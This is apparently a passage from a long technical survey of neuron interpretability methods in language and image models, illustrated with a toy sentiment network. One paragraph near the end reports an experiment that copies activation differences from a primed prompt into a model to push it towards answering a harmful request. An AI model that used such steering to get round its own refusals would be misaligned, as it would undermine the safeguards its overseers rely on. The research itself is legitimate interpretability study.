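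Only a global concept would justify giving a neuron one label for all text. To look for directions that represent global concepts in BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each band. By chance, a token's frequency would rise at every step or fall at every step in 1.7 per cent of cases. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of neurons and tokens showed such a trend, but only 1.9 per cent did so in all four datasets, so most trends in one dataset don't hold in all the others. That 1.9 per cent is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets, so BERT does seem to have some global directions.

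The evidence for local clusters is weaker. If a pattern comes from a cluster, a neuron's top sentences should be about as close to one another as each is to its nearest neighbours in the whole space. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the overlap between these two sets of distances on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.026 where people had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't. Both averages are very small, although the difference between them is statistically clear.

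They also considered whether unusual sentences or human error could explain the illusion. The 1 per cent of Quora questions that lay furthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 lists, but the illusion remained when they removed these outliers. The judges also differed greatly in how many patterns they found, from about 0.6 to 1.6 per set on average.

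The result for random directions may not hold for the neurons inside an MLP. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates of a layer's final output, and Arora and colleagues' work on verbs suggests that networks align their computations much less closely with such coordinates than with MLP neurons. But the choice of dataset can affect what any unit appears to detect, even one that computes something simple. On the toy network's plainly worded reviews (pairs 1 and 3), C fires on both positive reviews and neither negative one, so it looks like a detector of praise. On the reviews with negation (pairs 2 and 4), it fires only on the negative ones and looks like a detector of criticism.

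Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every description on several datasets. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes a similar point about recent claims that most neurons have one main function. The author asks which texts the claims rest on, and suggests testing them on unusual inputs such as gibberish, malicious prompts and invented sequences whose rule the model must learn from the prompt. This seems fair, because descriptions are most useful when they predict a model's behaviour on untried inputs.

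### When the router chooses the inputs

A network's design can limit which inputs reach a unit. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A neuron in one expert can therefore be active only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert.

Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared neurons in experts with neurons in ordinary MLPs by training classifiers to recognise concepts from a few neurons. The expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token. The paper covers twelve models, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one of them.

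But much of an expert neuron's apparent selectivity may come from the router. If the router sends mostly numbers to one expert, every neuron in that expert, even one with random weights, will have mostly numbers among its top examples. In November 2026, inneratom-ai reported that expert neurons look unusually selective only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. Selective here means that a neuron's strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. When they instead grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for sorting similar vectors into clusters, the neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked almost as selective.

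This suggests that much of the apparent selectivity in those two models came from sorting the tokens, so one can't treat it as a property of the neurons' own weights. The neurons' descriptions can still be true in normal use, because the neurons then receive only the sorted tokens.

The implications for other findings are less clear. Herbst and colleagues used a different measure of selectivity, so the k-means result doesn't directly contradict theirs. inneratom-ai hadn't run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model in which Tigges and colleagues found that a small share of neurons was enough. In that model, the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives, so sorting may explain less.

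### Networks that have learned nothing

A stricter test is to apply the whole procedure to an untrained network. If its units get equally good descriptions, a good description isn't evidence that training produced something meaningful.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream of each trained model and of several random versions. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, another randomised everything except the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and a third was the original model before any training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred.

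For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them from examples, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained one.

A random network still turns the word "Tuesday" into similar vectors each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on "Tuesday". The inputs that activate this feature most will all contain the word, and the description "the word Tuesday" will predict its activations very well. The control removes this regularity, which is probably why its scores drop sharply.

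The trained models did have different features, but the average description scores did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues measured how each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy in the same way that LAPE does for languages. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still find much more in trained models than in random ones, but they object to using average description scores as evidence of this.

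Earlier comparisons had found larger gaps between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite work on a one-layer language model, where description scores did separate the trained model from random ones, and on chess models, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs because its useful concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare in the way most words are.

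*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, repeated the comparison with other measures. SAEs from a trained model did much better than those from a random model at isolating known concepts and at removing misleading correlations from a classifier, but only slightly better on automatic descriptions. This fits Heap and colleagues' view that the descriptions are the weak point, although the random model's SAEs did better on one of the other tests.

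Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They mainly compared an ordinary SAE, whose descriptions averaged 0.90, with one whose output directions had to stay near their random starting values, which averaged 0.88. The small difference is weaker evidence against top examples than it might seem, because the second SAE could still learn when each feature should fire, and the descriptions depend only on that. Its output directions could also turn by up to about 37 degrees.

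They also tried fixing the input weights at random values, which largely determines what each feature fires on. Only about 30 per cent of those features scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5, so learning seems to make features easier to describe. But even 30 per cent would provide enough examples for a convincing selection.

### Describing what a unit does to the output

All these descriptions cover what makes a unit fire, but, as with the "John" neuron, they can miss what the unit adds to the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature whose top inputs are about business and financial competition, but which promotes the idea of war in the output. Together, the input and output descriptions suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would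 reveal alone.

They compared the usual method, which they call MaxAct, with two methods that start from the output:

- *VocabProj* applies the logit lens to the unit's output vector and lists the tokens whose scores it raises or lowers most.
- *TokenChange* fixes the unit at a high activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most on average.

In each case, a language model turned the examples or tokens into a description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested every description in two ways. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they generated text while amplifying the unit, then did the same for two other units. A judge had to pick which of the three texts matched the description,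 so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

MaxAct generally did better than VocabProj and TokenChange on the input test and worse on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MaxAct's descriptions passed the input test 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent for VocabProj and 74 per cent for TokenChange. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, they passed the output test 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for VocabProj and 54.9 per cent for TokenChange. Combining all three methods usually worked best on both tests.

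The best descriptions of units in the MLP layers scored only 45 to 50 per cent on the output test, compared with about 66 per cent for residual-stream features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which makes its units harder to steer with. They also call the output test fairly noisy.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared MaxAct's input descriptions with VocabProj's output descriptions for 100 features. The two descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 per cent the output description was a more general version of the input one. The remaining 13 per cent had no clear connection. They chose only features whose descriptions had passed both tests, so disagreement may well be more common among features in general.

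Output descriptions can also help to find activating inputs that the dataset lacked. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never fired in a public database and wrote prompts based on the tokens they promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the features in the residual stream and 9.1 per cent of those in the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and one other token. Such prompts are unusual, and massive activations often occur at the marker, so some of these features may have little to do with ordinary text.

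Like the J-lens, TokenChange averages over prompts, so positive and negative effects can cancel out. Fixing C at 10 in the toy network raises the score by 6 or 10 on the six reviews without negation and lowers it by 6 or 10 on the other four. The average change is only +1.2, so C would seem to push the score only weakly towards "positive".

### Descriptions that could turn out to be wrong

Top examples are a good source of ideas about what a unit does, but those ideas need testing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that such examples encourage researchers to assume, often without checking, that the examples are typical of the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that it is representative of the network as a whole.

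One recommended way to check whether the top examples represent a neuron's behaviour is to show where they lie in its full distribution of activations. If a neuron's activation is usually between 3 and 5 but its top ten values are all near 9, those ten examples leave out most of what it does, including weaker activations that may account for much of its effect. Some automatic pipelines also include examples from lower in the range.

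Testing the other two assumptions requires a prediction about the network. Leavitt and Morcos develop one in stages, starting from the claim that selective neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function. That claim can't be refuted, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. A second version is that if selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist. This can be refuted, but finding some selective neurons proves little, since a few might exist by chance or serve no purpose. A better prediction is that ablating them will reduce the network's accuracy.

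Their strongest version specifies where the damage should occur and how large it should be. If the network needs neurons that detect curves, ablating one should reduce accuracy on round objects, and ablating a more curve-selective neuron should reduce it more. It also includes a competing prediction that, if the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a combination that represents curves should do more harm than removing any single neuron.

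In the toy network, "D detects positive reviews" implies that zeroing D will harm the classification of positive reviews. Zeroing D changes nothing, so the description, though perfect, doesn't explain how the network works. "B detects sarcasm" implies that zeroing B will change the answer on N5 and no other review, and it does.

Zeroing C, a detector of "good", lowers the scores of P1, P3, P5 and N5 but raises those of N2 and N4, the two reviews that contain "not good". The obvious prediction was that the score would fall for every review containing "good", so the two exceptions point to the role of negation.

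## How much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest activations

Top examples can explain a unit well only if its strongest activations account for most of its effect. Two groups have tested this and got results that seem to contradict each other. In an image classifier, the strongest activations accounted for only a small share of each unit's effect. In a language model, zeroing the weakest nine tenths of the activations did little harm.

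### Top Impact

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, studied the image classifier ResNet-50 on 50,000 photographs. They set one whole channel at a time to zero and recorded what happened to each photograph's classification. For each channel and photograph, they calculated

impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

For each photograph, the change in accuracy is 1 if the network gets it right only with the channel, −1 if it gets it right only without the channel, and 0 otherwise. This change is divided by the number of photographs the network normally gets right. The change in loss is the normal loss minus the loss without the channel, divided by the total loss on all photographs. A positive impact means the channel helps.

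They then sorted the photographs by the channel's mean activation and calculated its *Top Impact*, the share of its total absolute impact that comes from the strongest fraction β of photographs:

TI(β) = sum of |impact| over the top β / sum of |impact| over all photographs

If all photographs mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. On average across channels, the top 0.2 per cent carried 1.5 per cent of the impact, the top 2 per cent carried 10 per cent, and the top 10 per cent carried 31 per cent. Splitting these totals into bands gives the impact of a typical photograph at each level:

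| Photographs, from strongest to weakest | Share of total impact | Impact per photograph (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| Next 900 | 8.7% | 4.8 |
| Next 4,000 | 21.2% | 2.7 |
| Next 20,000 | 46.0% | 1.2 |
| Weakest 25,000 | 22.5% | 0.5 |

A photograph that activates a unit strongly matters much more than one that activates it weakly, but there are too few strong activations to make up much of the unit's total effect. The top 10 per cent of photographs accounted for 12 per cent of the effect in the first layer and 39 per cent in the last group of layers.

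Neuron 136, in that last group, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, including snowmobiles and sleds, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. Descriptions based only on the top images leave out these animals. The two subjects may be more closely related than they look, since both appear in pictures of sled dogs. Neuron 140 responds to birds across its activation range, though to different kinds of bird at different levels.

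An average over channels can hide large differences between them. In the toy network, we can calculate Top Impact from the change in the score, and the strongest tenth of the reviews is a single review. Zeroing B changes only N5, so one review accounts for 100 per cent of B's effect. Zeroing C changes six scores by 4 each, so one review accounts for 17 per cent. Zeroing A changes every score by 5, so one review accounts for 10 per cent. The top examples would therefore show every case in which B matters, but they would not show that A matters equally for all the reviews.

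### Removing the weak activations from a language model

Tigges and colleagues tested the weak activations by removing them all at once. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, and the experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons in total in each layer. At every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and zeroed the other 92.2 per cent, which raised the loss by the 2.9 per cent mentioned earlier.

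They attribute most of a neuron's influence to activations above its own 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The other 94 per cent of its activations therefore account for less than half.

To find out what the influential activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped these small circuits into *modes*, each one a computational function of the neuron. Texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron serves the same function in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

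Weighting modes by their effect is a reasonable way to define a neuron's function, but it makes the neuron look simpler than counting everything that activates it would. The result also depends on the claim that weak activations have little effect.

The figure of 92.2 per cent excludes the *shared expert*, which processes every token alongside the chosen experts and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai calculated that the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons once the shared expert is included. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it had to keep 12 per cent of them to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

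inneratom-ai then applied this limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, in which every neuron processes every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
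| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The trend in the share supports Tigges and colleagues on whether weak activations are dispensable. But explaining a prediction requires dealing with the number of activations that remain, and the largest Gemma 3 model still has 286,000 at each token after the weak ones are discarded.

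*Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports how the loss rises in another mixture-of-experts model as one zeroes more of its weakest expert activations:

| Weakest activations zeroed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.14% |
| 70% | 0.94% |
| 80% | 2.6% |

Removing the weakest half of the activations barely raises this model's loss, but going from 70 to 80 per cent raises it more than removing the first 70 per cent does. At 80 per cent, the loss is already 2.6 per cent higher, which increases perplexity from 14.0 to 15.0, so this model probably couldn't match the result from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

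The number of activations that matter may also vary from token to token. To account for this, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, keep the activations with the largest absolute values until those values add up to a fraction p of the layer's total. If the activations are 10, −5, 3, 1 and 1, the total is 20, and p = 0.9 keeps the first three. They define *critical sparsity* as the largest share of activations that can be set to zero while the model keeps at least 99 per cent of its accuracy.

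Critical sparsity tended to increase with model size in the Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 models tested, which agrees with inneratom-ai's results. It also varied substantially between tasks, so a small rise in average loss can hide more serious damage to a particular ability.

A model can perform a narrow enough task using very few neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 were enough to reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's preference between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly, with the other neurons held at their average activations. They chose the neurons by estimated effect on that preference rather than by activation. A model needs far more neurons to predict ordinary text, which involves grammar, facts and style.

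### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies define "strongest" differently. Oikarinen and Weng's figure is for the top 0.2 per cent of photographs, while Tigges and colleagues' is for the 6 per cent of activations in a language neuron's two tails. Interpolating between Oikarinen and Weng's figures, the top 6 per cent of photographs would account for a little over 20 per cent of the impact. That is still well short of the majority that Tigges and colleagues found, but much closer to it than the 1.5 per cent for the top 0.2 per cent of photographs.

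The studies also rank different things. Oikarinen and Weng rank inputs within each unit, which is how researchers choose top examples, whereas the 92.2 per cent result comes from ranking units within each token. In the second ranking, a neuron that is always very active is kept at every token, even when its activation is low for that neuron. The result therefore doesn't show that one can ignore the lower part of each neuron's range. The finding about percentiles concerns each neuron's own range, so it is more relevant to top examples.

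Ranking units within an input can also favour units that have no effect. Suppose we keep the two strongest units on each review in the toy network and zero the others. On P1, this keeps A at 10 and D at 5 but changes C from 4 to 0. The score falls from +2 to −2, which gives the wrong answer, and the same happens on P3 and P5. Keeping three units per review gives the right answer on all ten reviews.

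A language neuron acts at one token, whereas zeroing a channel removes its activations everywhere in the photograph. Oikarinen and Weng rank photographs by the channel's mean over all locations, so a strong response in one small patch could count as a weak activation. But this can't explain the result for the final channels, because ResNet-50 averages them over all locations before it classifies the photograph. A final channel adds to each class score in proportion to that average, so its effect on the scores can't be more concentrated than its average activations.

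The most important difference may be how the two studies add up small effects. Suppose that zeroing a channel changes the loss by 10 on each of its 100 strongest photographs, and by 0.1, up or down at random, on each of the other 49,900. The absolute changes add up to 1,000 for the strongest photographs and 4,990 for the rest, so the strongest account for only 17 per cent of the total. If the signs are kept, the random changes mostly cancel, leaving a net change of about 22. Top Impact drops the signs, so it counts all of these random changes as impact.

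Joint ablation measures the net change in loss after zeroing many activations together, so small random effects from thousands of neurons can cancel. It also detects the effect of several weak activations that can substitute for one another, which zeroing one unit at a time would miss. But effects that cancel can still be real. A channel may help with one photograph and do equal harm on another, and Oikarinen and Weng's measure rightly counts both effects.

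The accuracy part of the impact formula also adds noise. Suppose the network gets 38,000 of 50,000 photographs right and has an average loss of 1. If a tiny push changes one borderline answer, the accuracy term is 1/38,000. A change of 0.01 in one photograph's loss contributes 0.01/50,000, which is about 130 times smaller. Borderline photographs can therefore dominate the total, even if they aren't the ones on which the channel is most active.

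Both studies also replace activations with zero. For a steady unit like A, this creates an effect on every input even though the unit's value never varies, so Top Impact looks evenly spread. Neither study would detect a neuron that is informative when inactive, as C is on N1.

One way to settle the matter would be to remove the weak activations from all units at once. For example, one could replace every activation between a unit's 3rd and 97th percentiles with the unit's average over that range, and measure the rise in loss. The reverse test would keep the middle of the range and replace the extremes. Running both tests at several cut-offs, in ResNet-50 and in a language model, would make the two kinds of network easier to compare. It would also help to report the damage separately for each task and compare it with that from random changes of the same size.

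If removing a unit's middle activations did little harm and removing its extreme ones did a lot, the top examples would cover most of the unit's effect. None of the published percentages measures this directly, so I would not rely on what I expect from the existing evidence.

### How far down the range to look

The cut-off also affects how many jobs a neuron seems to have. Cammarata calls the treatment of weak activations a big factor in the estimate that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job. He thinks weak activations mostly add related subjects. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Neuron 136 is harder to explain this way, unless sled dogs connect the subjects it responds to.

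Researchers can set the cut-off as a percentile or as a fraction of the neuron's maximum, and the two can give very different results. Suppose a neuron is close to zero on 99.9 per cent of tokens and between 1 and 10 on the rest. A cut-off at the top 3 per cent keeps all the activations between 1 and 10, along with many near zero. A cut-off at half the maximum keeps only values above 5. For a neuron that is always between 8 and 10, the same cut-off keeps everything. Cammarata is wary of imposing one standard on all neurons. Both kinds of cut-off depend on the dataset, as top examples do.

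### Describing the whole range

Oikarinen and Weng's answer to the problem is a *linear explanation*, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

P is the probability that the image contains the concept. It comes either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. The weights for neuron 136 include 2.78 for "snowmobile", 2.60 for "ski" and 1.97 for "sled". The method fits the weights to images from the whole range of activations. It adds a concept only if this raises the correlation between predicted and real activations by more than 0.02, up to ten concepts.

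For the final channels of ResNet-50, the SigLIP version of linear explanations reached an average correlation of 0.38 on new images, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method tested. Much of this advantage came from using more concepts, an average of 4.7 per explanation compared with one for the earlier method. When Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) limited linear explanations to a single concept in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the correlation was 0.24.

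A longer description isn't enough by itself. An earlier method divides a neuron's activation range into five bands and describes each separately, using 15 concepts in all, but its correlation was only 0.15.

Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this changed the network's loss. On their scale, a perfect prediction scores 1 and using the neuron's average on every image scores 0. The linear explanations scored 0.07, more than three times as high as the earlier descriptions, but they still captured very little of what the network uses.

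### Sampling the whole range

A description that is too broad can look good if it is tested only on the images that activate a neuron most. If a neuron responds only to dogs, the description "animals" fits all of its top images, even though images of other animals don't activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues instead measure the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across all images.

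Labelling every image is expensive. By one estimate, paying three people to label each of 50,000 images would cost about $600 for a single description. A small random sample is cheaper but tends to miss rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a sample of 180 images has an 84 per cent chance of containing no examples.

*Importance sampling* avoids this by choosing informative images more often and then correcting for the choice:

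1. Calculate the neuron's activation on every image, which is cheap.
2. Use SigLIP to estimate whether the described concept is present in each image.
3. Put both sets of numbers on a standard scale, with an average of 0, and multiply them for each image. Choose images with a probability that rises with the size of the product.
4. Ask people whether the concept is present in the chosen images.
5. Weight each answer by p/q, where p is the image's probability under random sampling and q is the probability actually used.

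For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 images contain the concept, and that half of the draws come from those 10. Each of the 10 has a probability of 0.05 per draw instead of 0.001, so its weight is 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02. The estimated share of images with the concept is then 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which is correct. Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.5.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method to compare descriptions of neurons in image networks. It needed about a thirteenth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy. In their earlier tests, raters got about 13 per cent of answers wrong. Because false reports can easily outnumber real examples of a rare concept, the team combined several raters' answers with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was. They report that this cut the number of ratings per image to about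 a third, and that the two techniques together reduced the cost about 40-fold.

The approach needs a way to guess, with little computation, where the concept is present, and this may not exist for every kind of input. In the 2025 version of the work, choosing images roughly in proportion to the square of the neuron's standardised activation was less efficient, but still much better than random sampling. That variant needs only the recorded activations, so one could also try it on texts.

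The best descriptions in the 2026 comparison had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations, so they accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. Descriptions written by large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the language models' descriptions focusing on the top images, which made them too specific to cover weaker activations. Linear explanations did best, but two of the researchers had developed that method, and it is fitted to the whole range of activations, which gives it an advantage in a test over that range.

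Tigges and colleagues report much better results for their language neurons. A model using their descriptions distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In another test, a model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token, and replacing the real values with these predictions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Both tests concentrate on strong activations, so the high scores don't conflict with low correlations over the whole range.

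## Comparing activations on paired inputs

A unit's activation on a film review can depend on the review's length, subject, wording and verdict. Averages and top examples don't separate these effects. To isolate one, a researcher can prepare two inputs that differ only in that respect, record the units' activations on both, and subtract one set from the other. Whatever the inputs share should affect both sets equally, so its effect cancels.

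For a unit with activations aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ on the two members of pair i, and n pairs in total, the usual formulas are

paired difference: dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻

mean paired difference: d̄ = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / n

paired t statistic: t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. When the inputs form two groups without partners, one can still subtract one group's mean from the other's and divide by a measure of spread, as Siam and colleagues did. Dividing by the standard deviation pooled over the two groups gives Cohen's d, which Zhou used as one of four scores for ranking neurons by their response to emotional photographs.

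If every input has a partner, the mean paired difference equals the difference between group means. Pairing helps by removing variation that the partners share. Suppose a unit's activation depends mostly on the length of a review. It is 12, 21, 33 and 42 on four positive reviews, and 10, 20, 30 and 40 on negative reviews of the same lengths. The difference in means is 2. The paired differences are 2, 1, 3 and 2, which gives a t statistic of 4.9. If we ignore the pairing, the difference is small compared with the standard deviation of about 13 within each group, and the t statistic is only 0.2.

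Small, consistent differences can give a higher t statistic than large, inconsistent ones. This is a problem for units that rarely fire. If a unit changes in only one pair, its t statistic is 1 or −1 however large the change, because the mean and the standard deviation both scale with the size of the change.

### The mean difference picks the unused unit

The toy network's reviews already form pairs. Subtracting each negative review's activations from those of its positive partner gives:

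| Unit | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Mean | Absolute mean | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −1.6 | 1.6 | −1 |
| C | +4 | −4 | +4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| D | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | 4 | infinite |

The subtraction removes A, as intended. But D has the largest mean difference, and its t statistic is infinite because its difference never varies. C's differences cancel out when averaged.

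Averaging the absolute differences recovers C, which scores 3.2. D still ranks first, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't change that, because D does distinguish positive from negative reviews. As with Top Impact, dropping the signs also stops random variation from cancelling out, so noisy units get high scores.

### Finding units by contrasting two conditions

Neuroscientists use the same subtraction to find brain regions involved in a particular mental process. In a *functional localiser*, a person does two tasks that differ mainly in that process, and the researchers look for regions that are more active during one of them. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute et al., 2025) applied a language localiser to 18 language models. It contrasted sentences with lists of non-words and selected the units that best distinguished the two. Ablating those units harmed performance on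 language tasks much more than ablating the same number of other units.

So this contrast does find units that the models depend on, but it is less clear whether they matter for language in particular or for ordinary text of any kind. Lists of non-words are unlike almost everything in a model's training data, and units involved in recalling facts or following a story would probably also respond more to sentences than to non-words.

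Subtler contrasts have worked less well. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for units involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. They contrasted ten stories in which someone holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph is out of date. Both kinds require keeping track of a representation that no longer matches reality, but only in the first kind is that representation a person's belief. For mathematics, they contrasted hard arithmetic problems with easy ones.

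They tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each model, they zeroed the top 1 per cent of units, the bottom 1 per cent, or a random 1 per cent (repeated 15 times), and measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Zeroing the top units did not do significantly more harm than zeroing the other groups on any of the six tests. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, zeroing the bottom units did significantly more harm than zeroing the top or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, the units from the arithmetic contrast mattered more than those from the theory-of-mind contrast.

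Each comparison included at most 11 models, so the lack of a significant difference is fairly weak evidence that the top units are unimportant. The other two results are harder to dismiss, and suggest that the rankings had little to do with the abilities they were supposed to identify.

Part of the problem may be statistical, because taking the top 1 per cent always produces a full list, whether or not any unit distinguishes the two conditions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 outputs each, or 131,072 units. With ten stories in each condition, about 1,300 of those units, or about 1 per cent, would reach a t statistic of 2.55 by chance. Repeating the selection with new stories would show how much of the list is noise. Jamaa and colleagues recommend using more varied material, for example by adding multiplication, division and logic puzzles to the arithmetic contrast. They also suggest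 running two different theory-of-mind contrasts and keeping only the units that both select.

The choice of units may also matter. Both studies used the outputs of whole transformer blocks, which are coordinates of the residual stream. A few of these coordinates can have massive activations, and zeroing one could badly damage a model whatever the task. Jamaa and colleagues acknowledge that units inside the blocks might give better results. Comparing the selected units with others of similar average activation would also help, and Zhou recorded each neuron's mean absolute activation to build such controls.

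The two studies also scored answers differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the candidate answers, while Jamaa and colleagues had it generate its choice. A damaged model can fail the second test because it no longer responds in the right format, even if it still gives the right answer the highest probability.

### Multiplying the difference by a gradient

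D ranks first in the toy network because a difference in activation takes no account of what happens to it afterwards. One can correct for this by multiplying each difference by the gradient of the score, much as Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations themselves:

estimated effect = (a⁺ − a⁻) × ∂y/∂a

For C, the gradient is g. In pair 1 the estimate is 4 × 1 = 4, and in pair 2 it is −4 × −1 = 4, so the two no longer cancel. B's gradient is always −1, which gives −8 × −1 = 8 in pair 5. D's gradient is 0. Averaging over the five pairs gives

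| Unit | Mean difference × gradient |
|---|---|
| C | 3.2 |
| B | 1.6 |
| A | 0 |
| D | 0 |

This is the right order, and the sizes are right as well. The positive review in each pair scores 4.8 more than the negative one on average, and 3.2 + 1.6 = 4.8. (In a real model, the estimates would not add up so neatly.)

*do we need sparsity afterall*, the 20-hour project on Gemma-2-2B, ranked neurons in this way. The author used the Dallas question and a version that named San Francisco instead, to which the answer is Sacramento. For each neuron, the score was

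(activation with San Francisco − activation with Dallas) × gradient of (Sacramento's score − Austin's score)

with the gradient taken on the Dallas prompt. The author then added the activation differences of the top-ranked neurons in layer 19 to the Dallas prompt. This raised the probability of "Sacramento" from 0.07 to 15.4 per cent and reduced Austin's lead in raw score from 6.15 to 0.43. A single neuron accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of the predicted effect. Many other neurons had a large difference and a tiny gradient, or the reverse, and did little to transfer the answer.

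Later runs changed neurons in several layers, but only at the last token. "Sacramento" overtook "Austin" in 9 of 12 runs. Changing five neurons chosen from the last eight of the model's 26 layers could be enough to produce this result. Subtracting the differences instead of adding them reversed the effect in all 12 runs, and changing random neurons had almost no effect.

The author also paired a harmful request with the same request at the end of a conversation that had primed the model to help. Applying the second prompt's activation differences to the top 100 neurons shifted the gap between two possible first words by 11.06 towards the word that began an answer. Doing the same with random neurons shifted it by 0.05. In the version of the model trained to follow instructions, the shift was only 5 to 7, and the model still refused.

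The controls are convincing but limited. The ranking estimates what copying the differences will do, and the author tested it on the same prompts that produced it, so it had a large advantage over random selection. It would be more informative to choose the neurons using Dallas and San Francisco and test them on other pairs of cities. The project used one model and few prompts, and the layer-19 result came after nine failed attempts with other approaches.

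The same experiments also show where gradients mislead. In layer 19, the estimates predicted that the gap would close by 7.70, but it closed by 5.71. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas copying an activation from another prompt can be a large one. Suppose that a unit E affects a score only up to a limit,

y = the smaller of E and 3

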